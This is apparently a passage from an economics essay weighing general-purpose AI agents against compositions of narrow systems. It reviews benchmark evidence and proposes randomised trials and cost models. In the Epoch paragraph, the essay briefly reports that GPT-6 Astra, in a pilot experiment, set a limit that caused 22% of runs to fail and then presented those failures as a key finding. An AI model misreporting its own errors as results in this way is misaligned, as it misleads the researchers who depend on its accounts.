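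The index's results also depend on who judges the work. The Center built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, where it matched the human verdicts overall. For GPT-5.5, however, it gave an automation rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave 6.3%. On one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a handsome picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this.

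The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. Its October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models received about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task. The two best met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

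Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again no model met the standard, not even the two in the title, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. The results leave out some successes, because Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try and that Epoch now partly automates.

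In October, the models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks where they had to judge what would be informative. Well-defined tasks are also the easiest to train narrow systems for. So even with general agents, people still have to do much of the open-ended work, where breadth ought to be most valuable.

### Value minus running cost

Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, come closest to measuring an economic return. They ran five general-purpose open-weight models on GDPval's 220 public tasks. If a model's work was at least as good as an expert's, they credited it with the value of the expert's time at the occupation's median wage, and otherwise with nothing. They then subtracted the cost of running the model.

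GLM 5.2 did best, producing $74.19 of value per task at a cost of $1.92. The smaller Gemma 4 31B cost 86 cents and netted about $40 per task, but it used less than a quarter of the energy and so returned 2.5 times as much per joule. The higher return per joule would matter to a firm with a fixed supply of power, but any other firm would choose GLM, which nets about $32 more per task.

These figures leave out the cost of checking the work and fitting the system to a workplace. Checking alone, at GDPval's average of $86 per task, would turn GLM's gain into a loss of about $14, although a user who knows the job well could probably check faster than GDPval's graders. The return also depends on how the expert would otherwise have worked. When Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM with experts who already used AI, its net value fell by 70%. Those experts worked faster, and GLM matched their work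 only about half as often. An AI judge scored all of this work, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

All four tests used general-purpose models, on their own or inside a scaffold. None used a combination of only narrow systems, which is the main gap in the evidence on whether such combinations can match the economic returns of general-purpose AI.

A fair trial of a combination of narrow systems needs thousands of similar jobs, along with the unusual ones that turn up among them, so entering one in these tests would not fill the gap. GDPval has only five public tasks per occupation, worth about $400 each on average. A team that spent $100,000 on narrow models for accountants could not recover it from $2,000 of work.

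### The missing trial

A good setting would be an accounts department that handles many invoices, supplier queries, tax questions and monthly reports. The organisers would recruit 15 teams of engineers and assign five at random to each of three approaches. One group would build general agents, each with a single general-purpose model and whatever tools it needs. Another would build compositions that may include general-purpose models. The third would build strictly narrow compositions.

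An inspector would have to check that the narrow compositions contain no general-purpose model. The inspector could test each part on unrelated work, for example by asking the invoice reader to translate a letter, and disqualify any part that can do it. The narrow teams could still use general models to write code or label examples while building their systems, because most real firms would. A smaller fourth group could build narrow systems without that help, to show how much that help contributes.

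Every team would get the same total budget, perhaps $500,000 for a year. It would have to cover engineers' hours, labelled examples, computing, model fees, and the time the department's staff spend explaining local rules. A team that needed less could keep the rest as part of its return. The final measure would be

net return = value of accepted work − building − running − checking − repairs − damage from mistakes.

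The department's staff would accept or reject each piece of work without knowing which system produced it. They should fix the standard beforehand. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes a test in which the freelance marketplace Upwork did this. Upwork took 322 jobs for which clients had already accepted a freelancer's work, and had experts write between 5 and 20 acceptance criteria for each. Auditors should also re-examine a random sample of the work some months later, because work with a hidden fault would otherwise count as a success.

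The teams would stop building after six months, and their systems would then face whatever work arrived in the next six, which could include things the teams could not have prepared for, such as an unannounced tax rule. The organisers would record how long each system took to handle each new kind of task and how much the change cost. They should not invent surprises themselves, because the number they chose could decide the result.

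The second half of the year should also include at least one major release of a general-purpose model. Teams could adopt it, but would have to pay for retesting. A copy of each old system should keep working on a sample of tasks, so that the organisers can tell whether results improved because the model was better or because that month's tasks were easier. A release can improve both scores and speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

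### An example with invented numbers

Suppose each completed task is worth $100. The general agent attempts every task, completes 75% of them and costs $4 per attempt, so it nets $71 per task. The strictly narrow composition covers 80% of tasks and leaves the rest to staff. It completes 90% of the tasks it covers, at 50 cents per attempt. Averaged over all tasks, it produces $72 of work per task and costs 40 cents, so it nets $71.60.

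Over 100,000 tasks, the composition comes out $60,000 ahead of the general agent. If engineers cost $100 an hour, that pays for 600 extra hours of building, or 15 weeks for one engineer. A composition of several narrow models could easily need more extra hours than that, and then the general agent would be the better buy.

The table shows how small changes affect the result. In the mixed composition, the narrow parts handle the tasks they cover and the general agent handles the rest, where it also succeeds on 75% of tasks. The figures exclude the cost of building the systems.

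| Change to the example | General agent | Strictly narrow | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $71.00 | $71.60 | $85.80 |
| Each failed attempt costs another $20 | $66.00 | $70.00 | $83.20 |
| A new release raises the general agent's success rate to 80% | $76.00 | $71.60 | $86.80 |
| One task in ten is new and outside the narrow parts' range | $71.00 | $64.44 | $84.32 |

Expensive failures favour the narrow composition because it skips tasks it cannot do, but it has to identify those tasks first. If it attempted every task and failed at the unfamiliar 20%, its figure in the second row would drop from $70.00 to $65.90, just below the general agent's.

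New kinds of task hurt a combination of narrow systems most. Its original lead disappears if its coverage falls from 80% to just over 79%, and a test limited to tasks the builders knew about would not detect any of that fall.

The mixed composition leads by a wide margin in every row. Some of that lead comes from assuming that the general agent does as well on the leftover tasks as on the rest. If it completed only 30% of them, the mixed composition would still net the most in the first row, at $76.80. If the mixed teams won, that would therefore be good evidence for dividing the work, but also evidence against doing without general-purpose models.

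A trial of this size could detect only large differences. Teams vary in skill, and if their results typically differ by $5 per task within each group, the averages of two groups of five would have to differ by about $7 to stand out from chance. To detect a lead of 60 cents, the organisers would need more than 500 teams in each group. A near tie would still rule out the large shortfall that critics of narrow AI expect.

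If the strictly narrow teams came within a few dollars of the general agents over the whole year, including the late tasks, Aguirre's claim about the benefits of tools would have much better support than it has now. If they kept up only until the new work arrived, the claim would hold for stable jobs but not for changing ones. If they lost only because of the engineering hours they needed, the result could change as AI makes engineering cheaper, so the organisers should publish hours as well as dollars.

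### Randomised routing in live products

Some companies, such as those in customer service, could run part of this trial now. They could randomly assign each customer to a strictly narrow system, a general model or a mixture of the two, then compare the value of the problems each one resolves with its costs. The result would count against the need for breadth if the narrow system did about as well as the others, and against narrow systems if it resolved far fewer problems, especially unusual ones.

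Reliably distinguishing a resolution rate of 71% from one of 73% takes about 8,000 conversations per group. A product like Intercom's, with two million conversations a week, would have enough for three groups in about two hours. The test should run much longer, because rare problems and changes in the business's products take time to appear.

Such a test is easy to bias by accident. A company usually writes its instructions and tools to suit the model it already uses, so any alternative starts at a disadvantage. Customers also learn what a product can do and stop asking it for anything else, which hides the value of a broader system. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the systems unless the company adds it. Since companies prefer to publish good news, an outsider should register the test before it starts.

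### Sudden loss of access

When a firm unexpectedly loses its general-purpose model and replaces it with narrow systems, the change in its output shows how much it depended on that model. Little change would suggest that general models aren't needed, while a large and lasting drop would suggest that narrow systems aren't an adequate substitute.

Real interruptions rarely provide such a clean test, because a customer cut off by one supplier can buy another general model. *Frontier Bakeoff*, a hobbyist's comparison of models, reports that the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about three hours after the test. But Claude Opus 4.8, which remained available, had scored slightly higher on the same small set of tasks. Users who switched to it would have lost little, and their experience would not be evidence about narrow systems.

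A better case would be a rule or security requirement that kept some firms from using any general-purpose model while similar firms kept using them. Researchers would still have to follow the firms for a year or more, because firms need time to build replacements and the immediate drop would exaggerate the loss. Narrow tools that general-purpose models had already helped build would hide part of the loss.

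### What buyers pay for

If firms keep paying much more for a leading general model when a narrow system is sold for the same job, they presumably find the general model worth the extra money, which would count against narrow systems. If they switch to narrow systems as soon as these become available, that would count against general models, at least for those jobs.

The premium is worth paying only on some tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A task that needs 100,000 tokens of reading and 10,000 of writing costs $1.20. If the work is worth $100, the model pays for itself by raising the success rate by 1.2 percentage points. If the work is worth 50 cents, no improvement in the success rate would cover the cost. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases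 on GDPx*, also say that many tasks can't justify Fable 5.2's price. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect leading models to matter most, such as chip design and finance, so it would be a poor guide to what the average firm should pay.

Prices are hard to interpret because the cheaper alternative is usually another general model. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and a user who chooses Opus for that reason gives up very little breadth. Customers also pay for speed, and Fable 5.2 runs 2.5 times as fast for double the price. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology, so a premium may disappear within months regardless of what happens to specialist systems.

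Figures on usage have a similar weakness. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold. But they use language models for tasks like reviewing literature, writing and coding, which AlphaFold cannot do. Use of both kinds of tool may be growing, so a rising share for language models need not mean that they are replacing specialised tools.

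### How long specialists stay ahead

Harvey's first custom model lost its lead in less than nine months, but a single case could be unusual. Researchers could list specialised systems as they launch, then test each one against every major general-purpose model released afterwards until one matches it. The results would favour specialising if most systems repaid their cost before losing their lead, and would count against it if each new generation lost its lead sooner than the last.

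Suppose a specialist costs $300,000 to build and earns $40,000 a month more than a general model while it stays ahead. If its lead has an 8% chance of ending each month, the lead lasts 12.5 months on average and brings in $500,000. If the chance is 15%, the lead lasts less than seven months on average and the specialist loses money.

The list must include specialists that never took the lead, or the average will be too high. It must also keep those that are still ahead when the study ends, since dropping them would remove the longest leads. Companies also retrain their specialists on top of new general models, as Intercom did with Apex 2.0. The product then stays ahead even though its original model has fallen behind, so researchers should count the product and the model separately and include the cost of retraining. They should track cost as well as quality.

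Companies mostly sell derived specialists, so nearly all of this evidence would be about them, and it would be of little use for judging strictly narrow systems.

### From one firm to the whole economy

Even a perfect trial in accounts departments would not settle the effect on economic growth, partly because it would value work at today's prices. A task is worth $100 in the trial because people now charge about that much. If every firm could get it done for $4, competition would drive the price down, and one more completed task would add much less than $100. Buyers would gain what sellers lost, and would also gain from uses that were too expensive before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that American consumers already get $172 billion of value a year from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, none of which would appear in the accounts of the firms in the trial.

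The trial would also count unpaid wages as savings without tracking what happened to the people who lost their jobs, and it would not measure research. In RAND's simulations, growth takes off only when agents do nearly all the research, so a combination of narrow systems that processed invoices as well as general agents might still leave the economy growing much more slowly. A second trial in research laboratories would help, but comparing teams would not capture the benefits of their discoveries to other firms.

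A one-year trial also could not detect a growth difference as small as a tenth of a percentage point a year. If general agents raised growth by that much, they would make up the narrow composition's original 60-cent lead within nine years, because that lead is a one-time gain of less than 1% of output.

A trial could still supply some of the figures that growth models lack, such as the share of incoming work that narrow systems cover, the time it takes to add a component for a new task, and the engineering hours each component requires. Economists would need to combine these with estimates of how easily people can move into the remaining work. They can get those estimates only by following workers across many firms for years.
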